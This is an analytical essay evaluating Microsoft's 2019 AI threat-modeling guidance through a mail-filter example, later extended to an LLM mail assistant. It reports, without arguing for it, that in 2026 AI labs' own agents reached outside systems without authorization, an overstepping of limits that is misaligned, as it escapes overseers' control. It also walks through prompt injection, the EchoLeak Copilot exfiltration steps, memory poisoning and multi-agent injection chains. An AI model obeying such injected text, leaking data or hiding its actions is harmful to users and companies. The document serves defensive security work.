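Multiplying likelihood by impact ranks poisoning joint last, two years after Marshall and colleagues called it the greatest threat, whereas ranking by impact alone puts it joint first. The low likelihood rating also soon looked doubtful, because Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 how cheaply an attacker could poison public datasets.

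The main objection to Microsoft's advice is that impact alone may not help a small team choose which threats to address first. Of the 15 entries in the 2019 guidance, six are always Critical and another three can be, and a team with two engineers can't start on nine threats at once. Other schemes still use likelihood. *CORTEX* (2025), a method for scoring AI risks, begins by multiplying likelihood by impact, and MSRC considers how easy a flaw is to exploit.

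The objection is right about the order of work but doesn't justify ignoring rare threats. The team can group its threats by impact and order each group by likelihood. Every severe threat then gets at least a basic plan. For a backdoored base model, that might be a tested replacement and a named person who can switch to it. Microsoft also recommends limiting the "blast radius", or how far a failure can spread. For the mail filter, the team could run each nightly model on 5 percent of mailboxes for an hour before using it everywhere.

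### The mail filter's ranked threats

The ratings below follow the 2019 guidance, with two exceptions. Evasion drops to Important because it bypasses a security feature, and membership inference uses MSRC's rating. The likelihoods are the team's estimates. Each threat has one owner because a shared task is easy to neglect.

| Rank | Threat | Impact; likelihood | Owner | Mitigation | The mitigation has failed if |
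|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Malicious code in a library or model file | Critical; high | Build engineer | Lock file with hashes, cooldown, isolated loading | A test package with the wrong hash installs |
| 2 | False reports against a chosen sender | Critical; high | Data science lead | Alarms for each sender, delayed labels | 100 planted reports against a test newsletter reach the training job without an alarm |
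| 3 | Stolen key to the storage account | Critical; medium | Cloud security engineer | Short-lived keys, signed hashes kept elsewhere | The training job runs after a colleague changes one stored label |
| 4 | Altered pages in the public corpus | Critical; medium | Data engineer | Training without the corpus, or from one fixed copy | A page altered after the download date reaches the training store |
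| 5 | Backdoored base model | Critical; low | Model engineer | Trigger search, tested replacement | The search misses a harmless planted trigger, or the replacement takes over a day |
| 6 | Disguised phishing messages | Important; high | Detection engineer | Character cleanup, monotonic features, adversarial training | A tester gets more than 10 of 100 blocked messages through |
| 7 | Customer who copies the model | Important; high | API engineer | Verdicts without scores, search for related queries | A colleague with an ordinary key builds a close copy before anyone notices |
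| 8 | Random mislabeling | Important; low | Operations engineer | Daily alarm, saved models | Restoring last week's model takes over an hour |
| 9 | Membership inference | Moderate; low | Privacy lead | Less memorization, minimal output | An attack is right about more than 120 of 200 invented memos, half of them in the training data |

Disguised phishing ranks only sixth, although criminals attempt it every day. It will still take more of the team's time than the rare threats ranked above it, because a daily attack needs automated defenses that somebody keeps up to date.

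Its test also needs the most care. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), which describes a layered defense that failed against an attacker who had read its specification, argues that testers should know how a defense works and be free to change tactics. The tester should therefore get the filter's design documents as well as an ordinary customer's key. Microsoft's 2021 announcement describes a tool that runs standard attacks on text models. It provides a quick first check, but a person has to read every message that gets through. If the tester had to delete the link to lower the score, the message no longer works as phishing and shouldn't count against the filter.

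## Applying the questions to language models and agents

The 2019 questions suit the mail filter because its classifier only reads a message and returns a score. Suppose the company replaces the classifier with an assistant built on a language model. The assistant still warns users about phishing, but it also summarizes their mail, searches the company's files, stores facts from earlier sessions and sends messages on request. Developers call such a program an agent because it can choose actions and carry them out through other software, called its tools. The company rents the model from a supplier and doesn't train it further. Each assistant has its user's permissions.

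This team does no training, so it could skip many of the questions if it took them literally. Thirteen of the 28 questions in the data group mention training. The table matches the main concerns about the assistant with the nearest question from Marshall and colleagues.

| Concern about the assistant | Nearest question from 2019 | Does the question catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's model may have a backdoor | Are you using pre-built models from third parties? | Yes |
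| An answer may expose private mail or files | Can your model output sensitive data? | Yes |
| An answer may contain links or images that the user doesn't need | Does the model output only what its goal requires? | Yes |
| An attacker may make the assistant send abusive messages | Can an attacker damage your reputation by forcing specific actions? | Yes, but only as a risk of bad publicity |
| Strangers can write text that the assistant will read | Who can contribute to the datasets you train from? | Only if the team also counts what the assistant reads |
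| A false entry may get into the assistant's memory | Do you control additions, updates and deletions in your training data? | Only if the team applies it to memory |
| Nobody can tell which document led to a bad answer | Could you trace a problem to its introduction into the dataset? | Only if the team also traces retrieved documents |
| Text in an email may work as an instruction | Have you defined a well-formed input? | No |
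| The assistant may have more power than a task requires | None | No |
| One agent may pass an attacker's text to another | None | No |
| Users may act on a wrong answer without checking it | If outputs are wrong but cause no errors, how would you know? | No, because it concerns what the team notices |

### Instructions and data in one stream

The most serious gap is prompt injection, in which a language model treats text in its input as an instruction and follows it, against the intent of its operator or user. In the indirect form, an attacker who isn't using the assistant puts the text in something it will read for somebody else.

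Before the model answers a request, the service assembles a prompt, which is everything the model will read. For the mail assistant, the prompt has four parts:

1. the company's standing instructions, known as the system prompt
2. relevant entries from the assistant's memory
3. the user's request, such as a summary of the morning's mail
4. the messages and files that the assistant has retrieved

The service joins these parts into one sequence of tokens, and the model generates a continuation. Suppose one of the morning's messages is a supplier's newsletter that ends with a request to find the latest salary file and send it to an outside address. That request is in the same sequence as the user's, and the model may follow it.

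The web shop could protect its database by passing search terms as parameters, but a language model has no separate channel for data. A team can still draw a trust boundary between the mail store and the prompt, but the usual checks at a boundary don't stop the newsletter, because its sender is genuine, the mail service accepts messages from anyone, and the format is correct.

A hostile message could cause the old classifier to mislabel that message, but it couldn't affect other mail unless it entered the training data. An injected instruction takes effect as soon as the assistant reads it, and a single message can be enough. It doesn't change the training data or the model's weights, so clean data and an honest supplier don't prevent it. According to Microsoft (2025), indirect prompt injection was among the most common techniques in the AI vulnerabilities reported to the company.

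Of the 11 threats in the 2019 guidance, neural net reprogramming is the closest to prompt injection, since both divert the system from its intended task. But the mitigations for reprogramming, authenticating callers and closing the offender's account, work only if the attacker sends the query. The newsletter's author has no account with the assistant. The employee who asked for a summary sent the query, so closing the sender's account would lock out the victim.

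### Why defining a well-formed input gives little help

Marshall and colleagues ask whether a team has defined a well-formed input for its model and how it handles inputs that don't fit. This is easy to answer for a face recognition service that requires images of a certain size, or for a classifier with 20 numerical features. It is harder for a language model assistant, which takes ordinary language as input, so any text is valid. Microsoft points out that even a plain text file can contain an injection, as can images, audio and video if the model accepts them.

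Format checks catch some tricks. The team can delete invisible characters and white text on a white background, which attackers use to hide instructions from the human reader. But an attacker doesn't have to hide the instructions. "Please send me the signed contract by Friday" is a normal sentence in business mail. It is harmless if the assistant reports it to the user, but the same wording is harmful if the assistant obeys it for a stranger.

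A useful rule would therefore need to cover who wrote the text and what authority that person has. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, a page of security advice for organizations, says traditional input validation is insufficient because the model can't tell the user's input from outside content.

### The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft had this problem in its own product. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for the company's office programs, and it can read the mail and files that its user can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security reported a flaw to Microsoft that they named EchoLeak, now listed as CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the attack from the researchers' report:

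1. The attacker emails an employee. The message reads like a business request to a person, so Microsoft's classifier for prompt injection doesn't flag it.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves the attacker's message along with internal documents.
3. Following the message, Copilot puts confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. A filter should remove links to outside sites, but it misses a less common way of writing them.
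4. The employee's program tries to load the image automatically. It blocks unknown sites, but the address leads through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list, which passes the request and the details to the attacker.

The researchers called the attack "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to open a link or an attachment, only use Copilot as usual. The attacker's message also included an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot's answer gave no sign of where the image had come from.

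Microsoft finished fixing its servers in May 2025, and customers didn't have to do anything. It disclosed the flaw on 11 June and knew of no attack on a customer. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or Critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, or High. Both rated the attack as needing no privileges and no user action.

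Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported the researchers' claim that EchoLeak was the first zero-click AI vulnerability. The claim depends heavily on the term "zero-click". *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, which a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. An attack using that flaw also began with an email and made Copilot collect private data, but the user had to click a link to send the data out. Willison counted a dozen products with similar weaknesses in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025). EchoLeak is therefore better evidence of a recurring design problem than of a new kind of attack.

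The 2019 question about well-formed input would not have found the attack, because the email was well formed, but the question about necessary output might have. A project summary rarely needs an image from an outside website, and a reviewer who asked why Copilot could display one would have been examining the route the attacker used to get data out. But the reviewer would have had to ask this even though nothing was wrong with the system's training data.

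### Making injection less likely and limiting the harm

Microsoft divides its defenses into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which are meant to make a particular attack impossible. Spotlighting, a probabilistic technique, marks outside text so that the model can recognize it. The service can put a random marker before and after the text, insert a special character between its words, or encode the whole text in different symbols. The system prompt then instructs the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. The model usually follows this rule, but is not guaranteed to.

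A second framework named *STRIDE-AI* (2026), not by Mauri and Damiani, includes a small test on a chatbot that read customers' emails. Putting markers around the emails and stripping out formatting code reduced the attack success rate from 80 to 15 percent.

Microsoft also uses a classifier, Prompt Shields, to detect injections before the model acts on them. Suppose the classifier caught 99 percent of attempts on the mail assistant. If an attacker sent 100 differently worded messages, each with an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 percent. If the classifier also flagged one legitimate message in a thousand, it would interfere with about 245 a day. The classifier is worth having, but the team can't rely on it to protect the salary file.

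Deterministic defenses limit what happens after an injection succeeds. For example, ordinary code can refuse to load external images, whatever the model writes. Microsoft compares this approach to the protections that stop attackers from exploiting a memory error in a program.

But the guarantee applies only to what the rule covers. Copilot's link filter and its list of approved sites were both fixed rules, and EchoLeak got past both. The filter didn't recognize one way of writing a link, and the approved list included a service that would fetch content from other sites. A rule that blocked all images would have made such mistakes less likely, but it would also have blocked some useful pictures.

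Willison tests for the risk of data theft by checking whether a system combines access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. The mail assistant has all three. It can't do its job without private mail, and strangers will always write to its users, so the team has most control over how the assistant can send data out. The test doesn't cover instructions that do damage inside the company, such as deleting files or sending phishing messages to colleagues.

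### Retrieved documents and memory as dependencies

The mail filter's team kept an inventory of outside data and models. For the assistant, that inventory would also have to include every mailbox, folder and website it can read from, because their contents affect its behavior as soon as it retrieves them, with no overnight delay in which an alarm could go off. The question about who can contribute to the training data is still useful if the team changes "train from" to "read from". For the assistant, the answer is anyone who can send an email or share a file.

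An AI assistant's memory can prolong the effect of a single malicious document. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026), posted on 22 June, gives a hypothetical example. A user opens a shared document containing hidden instructions to send out the user's schedule, and the assistant does nothing unusual. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions. The assistant changes its memory, and the attacker receives every update to the schedule from then on.

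An investigator who read only the later conversation would find nothing that explained the change. Going back to an earlier model would not help either, because the memory is stored separately. The team would have to find the bad entry and everything else the assistant saved from the same document. Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI systems* therefore advises teams to label each entry with its source, the identity behind it, the time and the model version. Without those labels, the safest course would be to erase everything in the assistant's memory for that user.

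Attempts to plant memories in AI assistants are already common. Over 60 days, Microsoft found about 50 such prompts from 31 companies in emailed links. Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompts Microsoft found also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it. The companies were real businesses seeking publicity. Microsoft counted attempts and says their effect varied between assistants and over time, so the figures don't show how many memories changed.

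The buttons also bypass spotlighting, a defense that works on documents. Spotlighting separates the user's words from outside text, but the button submits the company's text as if the user had typed it. The mail assistant would need to ask for confirmation before saving such an entry, even when the instruction seems to come from the user.

Microsoft advises treating an assistant's memory as both a store of private data and something that controls the assistant. The team should check each entry when it is saved and again when it is retrieved, since an entry that was accurate when saved may be out of date or harmful a few months later. The assistant should never save passwords or payment details. Ordinary access controls, not the system prompt, should keep each user's memories separate from other users' memories. These checks slow retrieval and add to the logs the team has to store and protect.

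### What the assistant is allowed to do

An injected instruction can only trigger actions the assistant is able to take, so the damage depends on the assistant's tools. The old classifier could at worst give a wrong score. An assistant that can send mail could email phishing links to a user's colleagues, and Microsoft notes that these emails would pass the usual checks for forged senders because they would come from the user's own account.

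Marshall and colleagues do not include a question about this, but their guidance builds on ordinary SDL work, which helps here. Applying STRIDE to the assistant as a process would identify elevation of privilege as a threat. The usual remedy, giving a program only the permissions it needs, still applies. Ordinary code has to enforce those limits, because a model that follows an attacker's instruction to send a file may also disregard the company's instruction not to send it.

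| The assistant can | An injected instruction could | A limit in ordinary code |
|---|---|---|
| Read the user's mail | Find contracts or links for resetting passwords | Keep messages with a confidential label out of the prompt |
| Search company files | Collect files that the user can open but doesn't need for the task | Search only the folders that the user selects |
| Write to memory | Continue to affect the assistant in later sessions | Save an entry only after the user confirms it |
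| Send messages | Mail out data, or trick colleagues | Prepare a draft, which the user has to send |
| Display links and images | Send data out in a web address | Load no images from outside and show every link in full |

Leaving the last step to the user, as Copilot does in Outlook, prevents many unwanted messages, but it works less well when people approve things by habit. Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, saw users ignore approval prompts in its tests. In other cases, a rule in poisoned memory bypassed the prompts. The team building the assistant should therefore ask for approval rarely, show exactly what the assistant will send and to whom, and keep the approval rules somewhere the assistant can't change.

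### Chains of agents

Some systems split the work among several agents. In a post about observability, or how well a team can see what a running system is doing, Microsoft describes an email agent that asks a research agent to search the web. The research agent reads a page containing hidden instructions and passes the content back. The email agent treats the content as trusted because it came from the research agent, and forwards confidential documents to outsiders.

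A team that monitors only speed and failures would see nothing wrong, because no request fails and no program reports an error. Each agent's permissions may also be reasonable on their own. The research agent can't read the mail and the email agent can't browse the web, but together they connect a stranger's web page to a private mailbox.

A data flow diagram can show this if the team draws the agents as separate processes with trust boundaries between them. The team also needs to treat outside text as untrusted even after another agent has read, summarized or translated it. If the research agent's answer draws on a public web page, the email agent should treat the answer as untrusted, just as it would the page.

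To investigate an incident, the team also needs a record of what entered each prompt, where it came from and how much the team trusted it. Microsoft recommends keeping one identifier for a whole conversation, because an attack can develop over many harmless-looking steps. It also suggests that a system may not be ready for release if the team can't reconstruct an agent's run from the logs. Those logs would contain users' mail and the assistant's answers, so they need strict access controls and a retention limit.

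### Wrong answers that users believe

The assistant can also do harm without an attacker. If a supplier writes that its bank details will change in June and the assistant's summary leaves out the month, an employee could pay the May invoice into the wrong account. The mail filter can make mistakes too, but its score doesn't replace the message, whereas an employee may read a fluent summary instead of the original.

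Marshall and colleagues ask how a team would know about wrong outputs that cause no errors, and what telemetry it would need to prove to customers that a model's output is trustworthy. Both questions are sensible, but in the second they assume that customers trust the model too little. Microsoft's February 2026 post on threat modeling warns of the opposite problem, overreliance, in which people accept wrong answers because the design makes errors hard to spot. To reduce overreliance, the mail assistant could show the sentence from the email that supports each important claim, and require users to open the original before they change payment details.

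In 2026, AI laboratories also reported that their own agents had reached outside systems without authorization. A threat model built around outside attackers doesn't cover this danger.

### Microsoft's revisions in 2026

Microsoft acknowledged much of this when it announced its SDL for AI on 3 February 2026. Microsoft wrote that traditional threat models didn't account for prompt injection or malicious interactions with tools, and it listed six areas for new guidance:

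- threat modeling for AI
- observability
- protection of AI memory
- identity and access control for agents
- the release and management of models
- mechanisms for shutting AI systems down safely

Microsoft promised practical guidance on each area in the coming months, and by late 2026 it had published on at least three. The threat modeling post came later in February, followed by the observability post, which Microsoft describes as a continuation of the announcement. The memory post came in June, although it doesn't mention the SDL. It is less clear whether the other three guides appeared. Microsoft's advice on agents refers readers to Entra Agent ID, its product for managing agents' identities. Microsoft and NVIDIA also wrote a white paper on open-weight models, but it covers the risks of using a model rather than releasing one.

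The 2019 guidance by Marshall and colleagues begins with attacks on data and models, while the newer threat modeling post begins with what the team wants to protect. For the mail assistant, that includes the users' mail, the system prompt, the correctness of summaries, and people's trust in them. The team then maps the system as it really runs, including how it assembles prompts, what it retrieves, which tools it can use, and which steps need a person's approval.

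Prompt assembly becomes a separate security boundary. This is the most useful change for the mail assistant, because that step combines the newsletter's text with the company's instructions. A reviewer can go through the prompt and ask who can write each part.

The post also tells teams to decide which actions the system must never take. The mail assistant's list might include sending a file to an outside address without the user's approval, changing its own permissions, and putting text from private documents into a web address. The team has to enforce this list in code, not just state it in the system prompt. If the team can't defend a feature without unacceptable harm to people, Microsoft says to rethink it.

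Since some attacks will succeed, the post concentrates on limiting the damage and sets priorities more by impact than by likelihood. The SDL already let teams accept some risks, so the post overstates the contrast when it says traditional threat modeling assumes that teams can eliminate every risk. The new problem is that the weakness is the model's ordinary behavior of following text, so the team can't expect a patch to remove it.

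The post is less specific than the 2019 guidance. It has no catalog of attacks rated by severity and far fewer direct questions, so an engineer who has never tested a language model gets good principles but little help in applying them.

Microsoft then condensed the advice into a pattern, or short set of recommended practices, for its company-wide security program, the Secure Future Initiative. The pattern, *Complete AI threat modeling*, recommends that generative AI applications with sensitive data treat all outside input as untrusted and isolate it from system instructions. It links to the 2019 guidance for help with this, but Marshall and colleagues never discuss system instructions. Their guidance has rules for well-formed queries and a great deal about training data, but nothing on how to keep an email from changing an assistant's instructions. Microsoft's own pages on Spotlighting and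 indirect prompt injection would have been much better references.

### OWASP's agent guidance and MAESTRO

Following the same pattern, readers concerned with agents that use tools can turn to a guide from outside Microsoft, OWASP's *Agentic AI - Threats and Mitigations*. Like the second part of the 2019 guidance, it lists threats one by one, but its entries concern agents and include memory poisoning and tool misuse. It would fill several of the gaps in the table of questions above.

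MAESTRO, a framework from the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model up to the environment where agents interact. Like the Berryville analysis, it gives engineers a ready-made structure to compare with their own system. The mail assistant's team would still need its own data flow diagram to see how a stranger's email gets from the mail store to the tool that sends messages.

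Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025) found in *ThreMoLIA* that common threat modeling tools, including Microsoft's and OWASP's, weren't adapted to language models. For the mail assistant, the team could draw the diagram with the old four elements, replace Microsoft's 11 threats with OWASP's list, and keep the 2019 questions for the supplier and for any data the team later trains on.

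## How practical the guidance proved

There appears to be no published account of a team applying the 2019 guidance, inside Microsoft or elsewhere, and the company has released no figures on its effect. The closest is Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), which describes an Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning team that "routinely assesses" the security of critical machine learning systems with help from product teams. The post recommends the guidance to developers but doesn't say whether that team uses it, how many systems the team has assessed or what it found.

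All the evidence so far on how practical the 2019 questions are is indirect, but their effect could be measured. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024), which presents a tool called ThreatFinderAI, describes an exercise in which participants were asked to recreate a threat model that security experts had made for a healthcare platform. Researchers could repeat the exercise, give the 2019 questions to half the participants, and compare the threats that each half found.

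### Questions for the end of a project

Adam Shostack's main complaint about usability, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, was that the guidance's heavy focus on review questions implied that a security adviser leads threat modeling at the end of a project, just before launch. In his experience, keeping security apart from ordinary development leads to insecure designs and to conflict over them.

Microsoft's SDL instructions place threat modeling early in the design phase, because adding security then is "much cheaper and less risky" than adding it later. But most of the questions in the 2019 guidance are in the present tense, as if the system already existed. Shostack rewrote three of them in the future tense and added one of his own.

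| 2019 question | Shostack's version | What the mail filter's team could still change |
|---|---|---|
| If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know? | How will you know? | Which daily figures the label collector saves for each sender |
| Are you training from user-supplied inputs? | Will you be training from them? | Whether the report button feeds the training store at all |
| What steps do you take to secure the connection to online data? | What steps will you take? | Whether the corpus fetcher checks hashes |
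| None | What will you do to onboard each new data source? | Who approves a source, and which checks it has to pass |

The tense matters most for records that nobody can recreate. Suppose the label collector ran for six months without saving which account reported each message. A review before launch would expose the gap, but about 45 million stored messages would still lack that information. If the team had asked the same question at the design stage, it would only have needed to add one field to a database.

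The future tense also has a weakness, because a team can answer "how will you know?" with only a promise. The mail filter's team should therefore use Shostack's wording during design and Microsoft's before release, when a reviewer can ask to see the alarm log. Shostack's new question is useful at any stage because it applies whenever somebody proposes another source.

### Trolls, publicity and bias

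Shostack also found the customer-harm questions too focused on Tay, the chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016. Three of the eight concern trolling or bad publicity: what trolling would look like, whether an attacker could cause a public relations backlash, and how the team handles biased data from trolls. These questions make sense for a chatbot that posts in public, but the mail filter's team could answer all three quickly without discussing the patient whose hospital letter was quarantined.

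The guidance hardly mentions bias, which surprised Shostack because Microsoft's earlier paper, *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning at Microsoft*, had listed recognizing bias among five engineering challenges. His examples of bias were face recognition that works less well for some racial groups and résumé screening that rates people differently by name. Only one of the 51 questions mentions bias, and that question is about trolls, so a reviewer would think of bias as something attackers introduce.

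Shostack pointed out that bias can also come from data that accurately represents the world. Suppose 1 percent of legitimate messages are in Portuguese, both in the mail filter's training data and in real life. Because it has so few examples to learn from, the filter wrongly quarantines 1 in 25 legitimate Portuguese messages, compared with 1 in 1,000 in other languages. The overall error rate looks excellent at about 0.14 percent, but the filter quarantines 98 legitimate Portuguese messages a day. Shostack acknowledged that Microsoft might cover bias elsewhere in its release process, but thought some repetition would still help.

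### The same text since 2019

Marshall and colleagues called their guidance a living document, but it is still dated November 2019 and still describes poisoning as the greatest threat "today". Microsoft has put its newer advice on separate pages, one of which describes AI threat modeling as an ongoing mindset "rather than a one-time checklist", then links to the 2019 questions.

A reader can't tell from the guidance which parts Microsoft would still defend. Teams can update the list themselves by following one of its items, which is to inventory news stories about attacks on similar products and consider the impact on their own. A team that did this every few months would have come across EchoLeak, although the guidance has no entry for prompt injection. But every team has to do this work separately, when Microsoft could have revised the guidance once for all of them.

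### A survey of 271 practitioners

A question is more likely to be worth a reviewer's time if many teams face the situation it describes. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, between April and July 2023. They compared academic attacks with real systems and did not test Microsoft's guidance, but their results show how common some of these situations are.

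| Situation | Share of respondents | Related topic in the 2019 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can't access the training data | 71.6% | Who can contribute to the data |
| The team adapts a third party's model | 48.1% | Prebuilt models |
| The team uses open-source code to develop models | 88.8% | Outside dependencies |
| Outsiders can send queries and see the outputs, but have no other access | 32.8% | Who can query the model, and what it returns |
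| Outsiders have no access to data, queries, outputs or the model | 25.1% | None of the access questions is urgent |

The top row is less reassuring than it looks, because about one in six respondents who kept outsiders away from their training data had taken most of that data from public sources, where strangers had supplied it. Ten percent took more than three-quarters of their data from these sources, and another 7.4 percent took between half and three-quarters. A reviewer who asked only about permissions would miss this problem, but one who asked the 2019 question about who can contribute to the data would find it.

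Respondents tended to allow either no queries to their models or unlimited queries. About 37 percent allowed none, 16 percent set no limit, and 16 percent allowed fewer than 100. Most published model-stealing methods need between 100 and 100,000 queries, a range that few respondents allowed. Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers often assume too much access. But a low limit doesn't make a simple model safe, because 21 queries were enough to copy the 20-feature version of the mail filter.

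The survey can't show whether teams would notice an attack, which is the subject of the guidance's opening question. Grosse and colleagues asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 100, how detectable attacks would be and how easily they could judge the quality of their training data. The answers were spread around 50 and contained too little information to analyze, so the researchers left them out. They also dropped a planned question about confidence scores after trial runs showed it was too specific for some kinds of AI.

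Respondents who knew more about AI security didn't report tighter access to their data or models, which is discouraging for any document that tries to improve security by explaining attacks. Grosse and colleagues suggest that business models or the type of application may determine access instead. If so, a data scientist who understands model stealing may still have to return exact scores because a customer's contract requires them.

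The figures have several weaknesses:

- Only 201 people answered every question, and 25.1 percent left at least one of the four main access questions blank. Among those who answered all four, the share with open queries and outputs rises from 32.8 to about 44 percent.
- Most respondents were in Europe or North America, and they described their own systems without any outside check.
- The researchers didn't send the questionnaire to people who said they only used products such as ChatGPT, so it says little about companies that rent a language model.
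- The answers date from mid-2023, before many companies connected language models to their mail and files.

A more recent paper, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), doesn't fill the gap. It surveyed only 12 professionals, some of them recruited through a 2023 conference. Respondents with a security background were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a machine learning background made no clear difference, but results from so small a sample are at most a hint.

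### What worked against deployed systems

Emre Kiciman, who helped write the 2019 guidance, took part in an exercise that attacked real products. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes the exercise, in which the team had full access to deployed machine learning systems with millions of users. The paper doesn't cite the guidance, name the products or count the successful attacks, but it is a useful first-hand account of where such systems failed.

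The attacks that researchers study most, in which tiny changes to an image fool a model, were not a significant concern. Most attackers couldn't make such precise changes to a model's input, and they didn't have to keep their changes small. Cruder attacks were more likely and just as hard to stop. Some of the guidance's most technical mitigations, such as feature denoising and certified defenses, address these small changes.

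Many of the weaknesses were in ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. Suppose the mail filter used one model to identify a message's language and another to score the message. If an attacker mixes two alphabets, the first model may misidentify the language, and the code then passes the message to a scoring model that wasn't trained on such text. Improving either model's accuracy wouldn't fix the code. Marshall and colleagues ask whether a team can track error rates across multiple models, but not how one model's error affects another model's output.

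Attackers also rarely succeeded on their first attempt, even when they knew every detail of the system. Evtimov and colleagues therefore recommend that a system stop responding after several wrong inputs. If each attempt has an independent 2 percent chance of success, an attacker has an 18 percent chance of succeeding within 10 attempts and 87 percent within 100. This supports the guidance's advice to enforce a minimum time between queries. But a simple lockout wouldn't suit the mail filter, because an honest customer with 10,000 messages a day would submit about 200 phishing messages. The team would have to count near-copies of the same message instead.

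Fixing a weak model was slow because other software often depended on the distribution of the model's outputs, and some systems had to run the old and new versions side by side until the new one had produced enough data. A new model would cause problems for the mail filter's customers if they had set their quarantine thresholds for the old model's scores. Evtimov and colleagues found it easier to leave the model unchanged and put separate defenses in front of it that engineers could update quickly. The 2019 guidance includes a question about whether a team can return to an earlier model, but not about whether the software around the model would still work.

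### Three newer methods on a similar mail system

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested newer methods on a system much like the mail assistant. A small company uses the system to read customers' emails and attachments and write market reports for them, with language models rented from Microsoft. Its data flow diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities.

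The researchers selected eight suitable methods from 337 search results and applied three: a framework for AI offered as a service, a framework called ADMIn, and ThreatFinderAI. They did not test the 2019 guidance. They compared the threats identified with each method against OWASP's list of ten risks for language model applications, though one of the ten risks didn't apply. The last column below is only a comparison of wording, since nobody has tried the 2019 questions on this system.

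| Risk | Methods that found it | Closest 2019 question |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 2 of 3 | None |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 3 of 3 | Can your model output sensitive data? |
| Flaws in the supply chain | None | How do you verify your suppliers' trustworthiness? |
| Poisoned data or models | 3 of 3 | If your data is poisoned, how would you know? |
| Other software trusts the model's output too readily | None | None |
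| Excessive agency, or more power than the task requires | None | None |
| Disclosure of the system prompt | None | Could someone query the model to learn how it functions? |
| Misinformation | None | How would you notice wrong outputs that cause no errors? |
| Unlimited use of computing resources | 3 of 3 | None, though rate limits are among the mitigations |

The comparison favors the guidance, because a broad question is easier to match to a risk than a specific threat found in a diagram. Even so, all three newer methods missed the supply chain risk, although the company depended on an outside supplier for its models. Marshall and colleagues had covered suppliers at length in 2019. Neither the newer methods nor the 2019 questions would have prompted the team to ask whether the system had too much power.

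Seven of the company's developers then rated the methods. ThreatFinderAI, the only method with its own software, scored highest on all seven measures, including the effort it would take to use regularly. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". To adopt any of the methods, the developers wanted templates or checklists, short training sessions, a clear owner for each task, and a connection to the ticket system where they already tracked their work.

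The developers had read a report of the results but had not applied the methods, so their ratings of effort are guesses. The study also covers just one system. The developers' requests are plausible, though, and the 2019 guidance only partly meets them. It provides a checklist, but without owners, deadlines or a form that a team could copy into its tickets.

### The cost of STRIDE

The 2019 questions add to ordinary threat modeling, which already takes time. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite an earlier study by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, who found STRIDE relatively time-consuming and prone to missing threats. The small company's system has 10 processes and 27 data flows. Checking each process for all six threat types and each data flow for three would take 141 checks, not counting the data stores. At five minutes each, the checks would take almost 12 hours, and the 51 review questions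 would add more than four.

*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) measures missed threats using programs with known, deliberate flaws. For a practice application called AzureGoat, one set of results included four flaws, among them a database injection and a way to run an attacker's script in a user's browser. Another set included the injection but missed the other three. A team therefore can't assume that its finished threat model is complete.

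Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite research that found written descriptions of the system and its threats sometimes more useful than data flow diagrams for checking an analysis. That finding supports the guidance's plain descriptions of attacks and slightly weakens Shostack's case for diagrams.

### Why companies don't adopt the defenses

Many companies never get as far as choosing a method. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports interviews with 28 organizations. Most lacked the tools to secure their machine learning systems, and only 6 were ready to assign staff to the problem.

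Some developers also believe they already have protection. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) found that practitioners didn't clearly separate attacks on machine learning from ordinary security problems. In 13 of 15 interviews, people mentioned a defense, and all of them named ordinary measures such as encryption or passwords. Nine of the 15 thought techniques they already used would work as defenses. Some may have been right, since a check built to improve data quality can also catch poisoned data. But encryption doesn't stop logged-in users from submitting false reports, and a team that counted it as a defense could skip the question about who contributes to the data.

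Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners and found that ordinary security still seemed to worry them more than machine learning security. The number of defenses at a company depended on whether it had been attacked or expected to be. Of the respondents, 82 percent said they knew about machine learning and about 35 percent said they knew about security, but only 17 percent knew about both and about attacks on machine learning. These figures support Marshall and colleagues' decision to write for two groups with different skills. The finding on defenses also suggests that a team with no history of attacks may never open the document.

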